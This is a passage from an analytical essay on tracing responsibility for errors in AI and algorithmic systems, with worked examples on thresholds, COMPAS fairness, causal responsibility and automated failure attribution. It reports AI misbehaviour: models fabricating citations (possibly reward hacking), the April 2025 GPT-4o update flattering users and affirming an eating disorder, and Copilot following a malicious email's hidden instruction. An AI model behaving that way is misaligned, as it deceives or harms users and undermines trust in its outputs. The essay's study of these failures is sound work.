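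Naboulsi tested the role of training more directly, with 900 questions about court cases and scientific and medical papers. Across twelve versions of open models, the rate of made-up citations rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent after. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in base models. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise from post-training would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it wasn't. The models may simply have been following the request for citations, and Naboulsi's conclusion about reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

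In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing objects that users want confident answers to any question and that weighing uncertainty takes more computation than guessing. If so, a provider that adopted OpenAI's solution might lose customers even after every benchmark had changed.

These disagreements affect who is accountable. If scoring causes the problem, the people who design benchmarks share responsibility with the provider, which chose to train for a high score, though the designers have no relationship with the benefits office or its claimants. If the model's design causes the problem, a provider can't promise to fix it through training, and a deployer that uses the model without an outside check has taken a known risk.

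### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI alone controlled the training, testing and release of the GPT-4o update, which should make it easier to assign fault for the model's sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared this account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

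OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, staff often tested many small changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the resulting model. During reinforcement learning, the company scored answers on several signals, such as whether they were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The weight given to each signal shaped how the finished model behaved.

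The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Using the clicks was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

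Changes to a scoring system that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose, in an invented example, that the original scoring puts a frank answer 2 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.8. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 1.2 points, and any two leave it ahead by 0.4. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.4, and training begins to favour it. Testing each change separately, or even every pair, would not have revealed the problem.

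OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for deployment measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model, favouring the positive results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

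OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By OpenAI's account, the updated model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT provided affirmations about hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

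If OpenAI's explanation is right, blaming one engineer's change for breaking the model would be a mistake. Each change may have been a cause by Porter and colleagues' test, but each had also looked beneficial when it was evaluated. Users who clicked thumbs-up also contributed, but they had no control over how OpenAI used their clicks. Only the company controlled the combination, because it decided how to weight the signals, which behaviours to test for, and whether to release the model despite the testers' doubts.

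It therefore makes sense to hold OpenAI to account as a single body, even if nobody can say how much each change contributed. The release decision is also easier to judge than the training, because whoever made it had a warning and overrode it. OpenAI accepted responsibility and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions. But it called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no figures that outsiders could use to check it. No forum had required the explanation, so by Bovens's standard OpenAI was only volunteering information.

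OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information about the changes. Caseworkers who used ChatGPT to summarise claims could have entered the same records on Wednesday and Friday and received noticeably different summaries, with very little notice that the processing had changed.

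## Outputs and the decisions made from them

The benefits system gives each claim a score. Suppose a score of 0.60 means that about 60 of every 100 claims with that score don't qualify. The score alone doesn't determine whether the office should refuse such a claim. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the system recommends refusal, how to display the result, what happens by default when nobody reviews a claim in time, and which claims to use the score for.

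Different people often make these choices. The supplier may ship the software with a threshold already set, and the office may or may not change it. A designer decides whether the caseworker sees "0.60", "high risk" or a red box marked "refuse". The office's managers decide which claims go through the system, and whether a caseworker who disagrees with it has to write a justification. None of these people handles an individual claim, so a file that records only the score and the caseworker's name leaves them out. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that a score can itself count as a decision when whoever receives it relies on it heavily, so the law does not always separate outputs from decisions.

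### Choosing a threshold

Call refusing a claim "acting", and let p be the probability that the claim doesn't qualify. Refusing is then wrong with probability 1 − p, and paying is wrong with probability p. Let C_fp be the cost of a wrong action (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of a wrong omission (a false negative). If right decisions cost nothing, acting costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average and not acting costs p × C_fn. Acting is cheaper when:

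(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

which is the same as:

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose the office's finance director counts only the office's money. A wrong payment loses 600, and a wrong refusal costs 200 in appeal work. The threshold for refusal is 200/(200 + 600), or 0.25, so the office should refuse the claim that scored 0.60. A welfare adviser also counts the harm to a claimant who can't pay the rent, and puts the total loss from a wrong refusal at 5,400. The threshold then rises to 5,400/(5,400 + 600), or 0.90, so the office should pay the claim even though its score is the same.

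*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate.

The formula can also be used to calculate, from a threshold, how much worse one kind of error is considered than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an office with a threshold of 0.25 treats a wrong payment as three times as bad as a wrong refusal, even if nobody there has stated that ratio. An ombudsman could ask the office to defend the ratio without knowing how the model works.

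Developers sometimes use a default threshold instead of choosing one. In scikit-learn, a programming library for machine learning, the default is 0.5, which treats both errors as equally bad. A developer who keeps it is making an assumption about costs, probably without noticing. The library's guide to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses data on German borrowers and assumes that lending to a bad customer costs five times as much as turning away a good one. Moving the threshold cut the total cost on test customers from 232 to 134.

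In that example the best threshold on the training data was 0.02, whereas the formula gives 1/6, or about 0.17. The formula is reliable only if the model is calibrated, so that 60 percent of the cases scored 0.60 are positive. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measures the effect of poor calibration. It counts a wrong automatic action as equivalent to ten human reviews, so a system should act alone only when it is at least 90 percent confident. With a calibrated model, the errors and reviews under this rule came to the equivalent of 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to the data. With a badly calibrated model they came to 0.99, almost the same as having a person review everything.

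Besides acting or not acting, there may also be a third option, which is to gather more information first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes two thresholds for doctors, one between withholding treatment and ordering a test, and another between ordering a test and treating straight away. The benefits office could similarly pay low-scoring claims, refuse very high-scoring ones, and ask for a payslip for those in between. A screen that shows only "pay" or "refuse" hides the option of asking for more evidence from the caseworker.

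### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose the office adds a flag for fraud, and 100 of its 10,000 monthly claims are fraudulent. The flag catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly picks out 5 percent of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The system classifies 95 percent of claims correctly, but 495 of its 585 flags, or 85 percent, are wrong. This happens because honest claims are so common that even a small share of them outnumbers the fraudulent ones. The proportion of cases that are truly positive, here 1 percent, is called the base rate. A system that never flagged anybody would be 99 percent accurate but would catch no fraud.

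*Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a model on the records of 17,441 hospital stays, of which 557 involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts for 3,532 stays and was right about 388 of them, or 11 percent. Some of the other alerts were still useful, because 29 percent of the flagged patients had a sepsis-related treatment, test or serious outcome within 48 hours.

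The share of false alarms depends on what people count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have installed. Of the patients it flagged, 14.5 percent developed sepsis. But the model makes many predictions during each stay, and when the researchers counted these separately, only about 4 percent of the alerts were right. A hospital manager might see the first figure in a report, while the nurses' experience is closer to the second.

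If each flag takes ten minutes to check, caseworkers in the benefits office will spend about 97 hours a month on flags, more than 80 of them on honest people. They will learn that most flags are wrong and may start closing them without looking properly. A caseworker who dismissed every flag would be right 85 percent of the time but would miss all 90 frauds the system had flagged. A new caseworker who has heard only that the system is 95 percent accurate could make the opposite mistake and treat every flag as near proof of fraud.

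When a fraud gets through, the file will show that the system raised a flag and a named caseworker dismissed it, but not that there were hundreds of false flags that month or who chose the threshold that produced so many. Hospitals can at least act on complaints from the people receiving alerts. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first Epic model in April 2020 after nurses reported receiving too many.

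A flag that is usually wrong may still be worth using. If it leads to a short phone call and each undetected fraud costs thousands, checking all 585 claims may be worthwhile. If it automatically stops payment, 495 honest households lose their income. The output is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the supplier's accuracy figures alone whether the office is using it acceptably.

### What ProPublica's 44.9 percent means

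COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending, has become the standard example of a dispute over what an output means. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and software from Northpointe turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their records over the next two years.

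Aich and Burch cite this analysis and report that 44.9 percent of the African American defendants labelled high risk did not reoffend, compared with 23.5 percent of the white defendants. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* show that this is a misreading. For Black defendants, with medium and high scores together as "higher risk", they are:

| | Labelled low risk | Labelled higher risk | Total |
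|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

The 44.9 percent comes from the top row, where 805 of the 1,795 people who did not reoffend had the higher-risk label. Aich and Burch instead describe a figure from the middle column, the share of people with that label who did not reoffend. That share is 805 out of 2,174, or 37.0 percent.

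Among the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, 349 had the higher-risk label, which gives the 23.5 percent. Those 349 were 40.9 percent of the 854 white defendants with the label. By the measure Aich and Burch describe, the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants, which reverses the gap they report. They also conclude that using the score would harm nearly 45 percent of African American defendants for no valid reason, but the 805 people are 22 percent of the Black defendants in the table.

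Both percentages matter, but to different people. A judge looking at someone with a higher-risk label needs to know how often that label is wrong. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend has more reason to care how often such people get the label.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data behind these counts had inflated the reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the mistake changes how often the label is right, so the 37.0 and 40.9 percent figures are probably too low. The correction has little effect on the 44.9 and 23.5 percent figures.

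The labels can mislead even someone who reads the table correctly. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 percent of women with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. If a judge treated a woman as more dangerous than she was because of the label, part of the explanation would lie with whoever at the county made that choice.

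### Why the fairness measures conflict

Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because defendants with the higher-risk label reoffended at similar rates in both groups, a property researchers call predictive parity. In ProPublica's own data, the rates were 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. ProPublica objected that the score's errors differed by group. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get the higher-risk label as white defendants who did not.

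Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score with predictive parity can't also have equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The quantities are linked by this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who get the label, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who don't. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with the label who reoffend. If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p differs, FPR must differ.

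In each of two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people, a label identifies 60 percent of reoffenders and is correct for 60 percent of the people who receive it. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The label identifies 300 of them, and because those 300 are 60 percent of everyone labelled, another 200 people receive it wrongly, or 40 percent of the 500 who don't reoffend. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The label identifies 180 of them, and another 120 people receive it wrongly, or only 17 percent of the 700 who don't reoffend.

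Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with more than two possible values. Their three conditions were calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for reoffenders, and equal average scores across the two groups for non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of judges estimating risks would face the same conflict as the software.

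This makes the racial gap in error rates hard to trace to a faulty stage. An investigator could find that the model worked as Northpointe promised and still find the gap. The base rates may reflect label bias, since "reoffending" here means a new arrest. Even with perfect records, somebody would have to choose between the measures whenever the true rates differed.

Each choice has drawbacks. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) estimated that satisfying common fairness definitions in Broward County would mean detaining some low-risk defendants and accepting more violent crime by those released. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) notes that American antidiscrimination law would generally bar attempts to equalise other measures at the expense of what the label means. It argues for finding ways to use algorithms that avoid the dilemma.

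Changing the decision may be one such way. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which people with the high-risk label get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. The average gap in penalties between Black and white non-reoffenders is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With penalties of 2 and 12 months, ProPublica's rates would give Black non-reoffenders about two months more than white non-reoffenders on average. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. The same false positives would then give more people help they didn't need, which is wasteful but much less harmful.

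Chouldechova also cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high risk. Even the lowest ratio puts the threshold for treating someone as high risk at a 1/3.6, or 28 percent, chance of reoffending. In ProPublica's uncorrected data, 29 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of Black defendants with the low-risk label reoffended, so a court applying that threshold would treat the average low-risk defendant as high risk. This is probably a reason to ask what the estimates leave out, such as a defendant's job or children, before using them to set a threshold for detention.

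### Use outside the intended purpose

In the benefits office, the 100 errors from using the score outside its purpose can happen even when the model and the records are sound. Suppose the supplier built the score for claims that staff had already marked as doubtful, half of which did not qualify. The office likes the results and starts using the score on routine renewals, where only one claim in ten does not qualify.

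Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when only the base rate changes. It is easiest to follow with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A score of 0.60 gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The starting odds were 1 to 1 among the doubtful claims and are 1 to 9 among renewals, so the corrected odds are 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 0.14. This is below the finance director's threshold of 0.25, which would now favour paying the claim, but the screen still shows 0.60 and the system still recommends refusal.

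Criminal justice agencies also use the same risk scores for different decisions. Broward County mainly uses COMPAS to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial, and ProPublica reported that courts use risk assessments at every stage of the criminal justice system, beginning with bond amounts. A score that helps a probation officer plan supervision may be unsuitable for setting a prison sentence, even though both decisions concern reoffending. Errors in the two decisions cause different harms, so each decision should have its own threshold. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) observes that the arguments over COMPAS concentrated on the tool and largely ignored how courts had built it into their decisions.

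A tool can also be used for the same decision in a new population. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the performance of Epic's second model varied widely among four US health systems, and advised hospitals to test it on their own patients. It noted that health systems commonly install such tools without local testing. Suppliers can't easily run that test for each hospital, and hospitals can't easily inspect a proprietary model, so they depend on each other.

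Responsibility for a new use lies first with whoever approved it, provided that the supplier had stated the limits clearly. A supplier that knew about the renewals and said nothing, or advertised the score as suitable for any claim, would also have to account for its conduct. However, there may have been no formal approval. A team leader might send over a batch of renewals during a busy week, the software accepts them, and by the following month the practice is routine. The score is displayed to the caseworker just as it was before.

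## Tracing a fault to its stage, and which stage carries the most risk

The table of errors in the benefits office assigns each of the 500 wrong recommendations to a single source. To build such a table, someone would have to work out which fault produced each wrong recommendation. Under the usual method, the but-for test, a fault caused an error if the error would not have happened without it. For example, if correcting a mistyped income turns a refusal into a payment, the typing mistake caused the refusal.

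### When two faults are each enough

Suppose the office uses its points score, which recommends refusing any claim with three or more points. A claimant earns 1,300 a month and has 1,200 in savings, so the claim should score zero points. A clerk types the income as 3,100, which adds four points. The supplier's software also drops the decimal point from "1,200.00" and reads the savings as 120,000, which adds three.

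| Faults corrected | Points | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | Refuse |
| Income only | 3 | Refuse |
| Savings only | 4 | Refuse |
| Both | 0 | Pay |

Neither fault passes the but-for test, because the clerk and the supplier can each truthfully say that the system would have refused the claim anyway.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the problem with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters passes the but-for test, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no supporter passes it, so it looks as if nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask whether a vote would have mattered if other facts had been different. If five of the supporters had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive.

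They use the number of changes to define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on this one. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each supporter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 election k is 5, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

The refusal of the claim depends on the income only after one change, correcting the savings. The clerk's mistake therefore has a degree of 1/2, as does the supplier's by the same reasoning. The legal test that Porter and colleagues use also counts both faults as causes, but its result is only yes or no. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the two approaches in detail.

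The degrees can change because of facts unrelated to either fault, even when the clerk and the supplier act exactly as before. If the claimant has a dependent child, which subtracts a point, correcting the income alone brings the total down to 2 and the system recommends payment. The clerk's mistake now has a degree of 1. The savings mistake would be decisive only if the income were correct and there were no child, so its degree falls to 1/3.

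The order of events can matter too. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's gets there first. Both throws are causes under a simple description in which the bottle breaks if either of them throws, but only Suzy's is a cause if the description includes whose rock hit the bottle. Suppose the benefits software checks income first and stops as soon as a claim reaches three points. It never reads the savings, so the supplier's fault isn't a cause of this refusal. Whether the supplier has something to explain would then depend on which check a programmer happened to put first.

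A court also could not use degrees of responsibility as shares for dividing compensation, because they do not add up to a fixed total. The degrees of the six supporters in the 6–5 election add up to 6, while those of the eleven in the other election add up to less than 2. *Responsibility and Blame* deals separately with blame, which also depends on what a person knew or should have known. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

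*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the degree ignores how many ways a party had of making a difference. Suppose the supplier could have prevented a refusal together with either the clerk or the team leader, but the clerk and the team leader could not have prevented it without the supplier, and nobody could have prevented it alone. All three have a degree of 1/2, although both successful pairs include the supplier. The paper proposes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each party's share is the fraction of all possible orders of joining a group in which that party's arrival gives the group the power to prevent the refusal. The supplier gets 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Unlike the degrees, these shares add up to 1, but someone still has to decide which parties to include.

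### Repairs that make a system worse

To apply the but-for test, an investigator imagines removing a fault and works out what would happen next. In a system with several components, removing a real fault can produce new errors, because another component may have adapted to the fault.

Suppose a scanner in the benefits office reads every income 300 too high. The income limit is 2,000, but the supplier tuned its software on scanned records and found that a cut-off of 2,300 gave the right answers. A claimant who earns 2,100 doesn't qualify, and the system correctly refuses because it reads 2,400. Then a technician repairs the scanner. The system now reads 2,100 and recommends payment. By the but-for test, the repair caused the wrong payment, but it is more accurate to say that the cut-off was wrong all along and the scanner's fault had masked the error.

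Nushi, Kamar and colleagues described this problem in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017) and called it component entanglement. They studied a system that wrote captions for photographs by passing each image through several components. They asked people to simulate repairs to individual components and measured whether the captions improved. This tests a repair before anyone builds it, and the results can differ from what inspecting each component alone would suggest.

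Similarly, in the GPT-4o update, changes that had looked beneficial separately apparently caused harm together. To find out whether a repair will help, an organisation therefore needs to test the whole system with the repair in place. If the scanner belongs to the office and the cut-off to the supplier, neither can run that test alone.

### Using language models to find the fault

Investigating errors by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Most recent work concerns agents, AI systems that pursue a task through many steps and use tools such as a web browser. Every step is logged, which should make their errors easier to trace.

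Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They called a step a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. If a run had several such errors, they chose the earliest. This is the but-for test with an added rule for picking one cause.

Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the labels, and they settled those cases by discussion. The researchers then asked language models to find the same agent and step, using three methods. A model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake.

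Reading the whole log was best for naming the responsible agent, and GPT-4o averaged 53.5 percent accuracy this way. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2 percent of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not consistently do better.

The results were more useful in aggregate. In the logs of the one hand-designed system, all three methods correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often. An office might likewise learn which component needs attention even if it can't tell a particular claimant what went wrong. That would help the people who maintain the system more than it would help a tribunal.

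Later tests suggest some improvement. *DeFA* (2026) repeated the step-by-step method on the same 184 runs and found the exact step in 22 to 27 percent of them. It came within three steps about 60 percent of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because many of these runs have ten steps or fewer.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used longer and more realistic tasks. They analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and had people mark the first mistake in each run. The best of six frontier models found that mistake in 26.8 percent of the software runs and 32.3 percent of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task did better than all six, so general ability may not be what matters most for this task.

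They also found that invalid actions, the most common mistakes, mostly resulted from earlier mistakes. The mistakes that started a failure were more often in reasoning and planning. Someone who counts mistakes in a log without tracing them back could therefore spend money on the wrong component.

### Is there one right answer to find?

The low scores might partly reflect how researchers set the task. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs and marked the steps they thought contributed to failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent by just one. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code.

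The researchers therefore ranked the steps by how many experts had marked each one and compared this ranking with one from several runs of a language model. On runs from the hand-designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 for agreement, while random guessing scored 0.13. On the shorter, automatically designed runs, it scored 0.79, while random guessing scored 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

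This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the results of Rahman and colleagues. Their annotators only had to find the first step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and they agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The frontier models still missed that step in most runs. People can apparently agree more easily about where a run first went wrong than about everything that contributed to the failure.

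Another way to get a definite answer is to create the fault deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made the 12,326 failures in the Who&When Pro test set by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. The cause is known, but the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on failures labelled this way beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, partly by detecting where one agent's written reasoning stopped. When the auditors added relevant reasoning after that point, the trained models lost up to 99 points. Buyers of a fault-finding tool should therefore ask how it performed on failures that arose naturally.

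Faults are also harder to trace when they start further from the visible problem. *DataTrace* (2026) tested agents on tracing data problems to their source. GPT-5 scored 0.88 when the source was one step from the symptom and 0.67 when it was three steps away. GPT-4o mini fell from 0.38 to 0.06. The weaker models usually traced in the right direction but stopped about one step too soon. In the benefits office, stopping too soon might mean blaming the model for a wrong score caused by a bad record in its input.

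GPT-5 mini, by contrast, named no cause in 60 percent of cases but identified the exact cause in 88 percent of the rest. This may be the better pattern for accountability, because a wrong accusation can harm someone, while an answer of "unknown" at least shows a forum that it needs to look further.

A fault may sometimes have no single cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes incomplete records, complete records in which the decisive step is hard to identify, and harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. It argues that better record-keeping can solve the first two problems, but that only the whole group of agents can be held responsible in the third. Better records may not be enough for the second problem, since the experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues had full logs and were still often unsure.

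It isn't clear how common the last problem is. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that in a large fraction of failed runs, only one to three steps determined the wrong result. *DCFA* (2026) handles the remaining cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but the chosen step may not be one where anyone behaved badly.

### The records an investigation needs

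Researchers who test fault-finding tools usually have the full log of a run, but someone investigating a real incident often has only a news report or a screenshot. Ezell and colleagues draw on aviation accident investigations to work out what else an investigator would need.

They describe an incident as the end of a chain of causes. System factors, such as training data, make a failure more likely, and contextual factors, such as an unclear request, trigger it. What they call cognitive errors, visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, come closest to the incident. They divide these into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. A benefits agent might miss a payslip, treat a weekly wage as a monthly one, refuse a claim when it could have asked for more evidence, or enter the refusal on the wrong file. The terms describe behaviour and don't imply that the agent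 thinks like a person.

The chain cuts across the three-stage model. Training data and software are both system factors, although one is an input and the other does processing. This arrangement makes it easier to record several causes for one incident, since an investigator can look for a factor at every link without having to choose between them. Different records help with different links:

| Record | What it can show |
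|---|---|
| Requests, retrieved documents and tool results | Whether the system received misleading or incomplete material |
| Logs from the surrounding software | Whether the software lost, altered or failed to block something |
| The model's written reasoning | How it may have misread the material or reached its decision |
| Model version and change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
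| Tool versions and error messages | Whether a database or another tool failed |

An investigator can tell from public information about the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker put a malicious email in a mailbox Copilot could read and that the software failed to block it. But that information doesn't show why the model followed the email's hidden instruction. The model may have mistaken the instruction for a request from the user, or its reasoning may have marked the instruction as malicious before it complied. Ezell and colleagues say that distinguishing these possibilities would require detailed logs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

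Those records may no longer exist when someone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If a claimant appeals after two months, the office may have to rely on whatever it saved itself. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. Keeping everything longer would help investigators but would also mean storing more of the claimants' private information.

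### Amazon's résumé screener

People who agree on what happened may still disagree about which stage a fault came from. Aich and Burch trace the bias in Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool to processing, but the usual explanation is that it came from the input. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon changed the programs to treat such terms neutrally but could not be sure that the programs wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

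There is a reasonable argument for placing the fault at each stage. The past résumés reflected a workforce made up mostly of men, so the input was a poor guide to who would be good at the job. But the résumés may have accurately recorded who had applied, in which case the fault could lie in processing, because the developers chose to train a model to find more people like those applicants. The fault could also lie in the output, since a résumé's resemblance to earlier ones was a poor reason to recommend anybody.

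Obermeyer and colleagues were better able to settle such a question because they could train new models that differed only in the label and compare the results. The public account of Amazon's tool comes from people who told reporters about it. Without a similar experiment, choosing between "biased data" and "a badly chosen training method" largely means choosing which of two necessary conditions to emphasise.

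The choice of stage matters less in this case because Amazon supplied the résumés, built the model and would have used the results. It would have to explain the fault whichever stage an investigator picked. If Amazon had bought the tool from a supplier, the supplier would have had a strong reason to blame the input, and Amazon an equally strong reason to blame the processing.

### Where faults start, where harm appears and where a fix does most

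The riskiest stage can mean the one where most faults start, where most harm appears, or where a repair would prevent the most harm. For the health algorithm, the fault started with the choice of label, the harm appeared when hospitals allocated places, and the best repair was to change the label.

The best repair for mistyped incomes may be a change to the review, even though the fault starts at the input. An office that receives thousands of forms can't prevent every typing mistake, but it could show caseworkers a payslip to check against.

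Organisations also respond to incidents in ways that have little to do with repairing a stage. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found explicit responses in 6,893 of them. Of the 23,994 labels they assigned to these responses, about 40 percent described something missing from an existing classification based on published frameworks. The new categories include restricting a system, taking legal action, applying financial controls, and avoiding or denying the problem. The articles record what organisations reportedly did, which isn't necessarily what would have helped most.

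### What incident counts can show

Incident databases seem to offer a more direct answer. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, includes a classification developed at MIT. Of the incidents classified this way, 958 are post-deployment, 22 are pre-deployment and 8 are neither. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses the same database, also puts the pre-deployment share at 2 percent.

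The coding records when a risk is presented as occurring, so it does not show that 97 percent of faults start after deployment. A system usually has to be in use before it can harm a member of the public. A developer who chose a bad training label in 2012 might cause no reported harm until years later. If the developer found the mistake before release, it would probably never appear in a database.

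*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) gives a finer breakdown of 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024:

| Lifecycle stage | Incidents | Share of the 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 29 | 14% |
| Deployment | 62 | 31% |
| Application, meaning use for particular tasks | 124 | 61% |
| Communication with users | 10 | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one incident can belong to several stages. Again, most incidents appear when people use a system. But the most common type overall was fake or non-consensual material, such as deepfakes, which a person may have made with a tool that worked as intended. Finding out which stage failed helps little with such deliberate misuse.

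The training figure is also misleading. Of the 29 incidents, 28 concerned companies reusing people's data to train AI, often without proper consent, and only one concerned false, biased or offensive material in the training data. The study classifies a chatbot's false accusation against a journalist under deployment because the statement appeared at that stage, although the model's training may well have contributed to it. The study also acknowledges that problems inside companies are underrepresented, because developers and the organisations that use their systems rarely disclose them.

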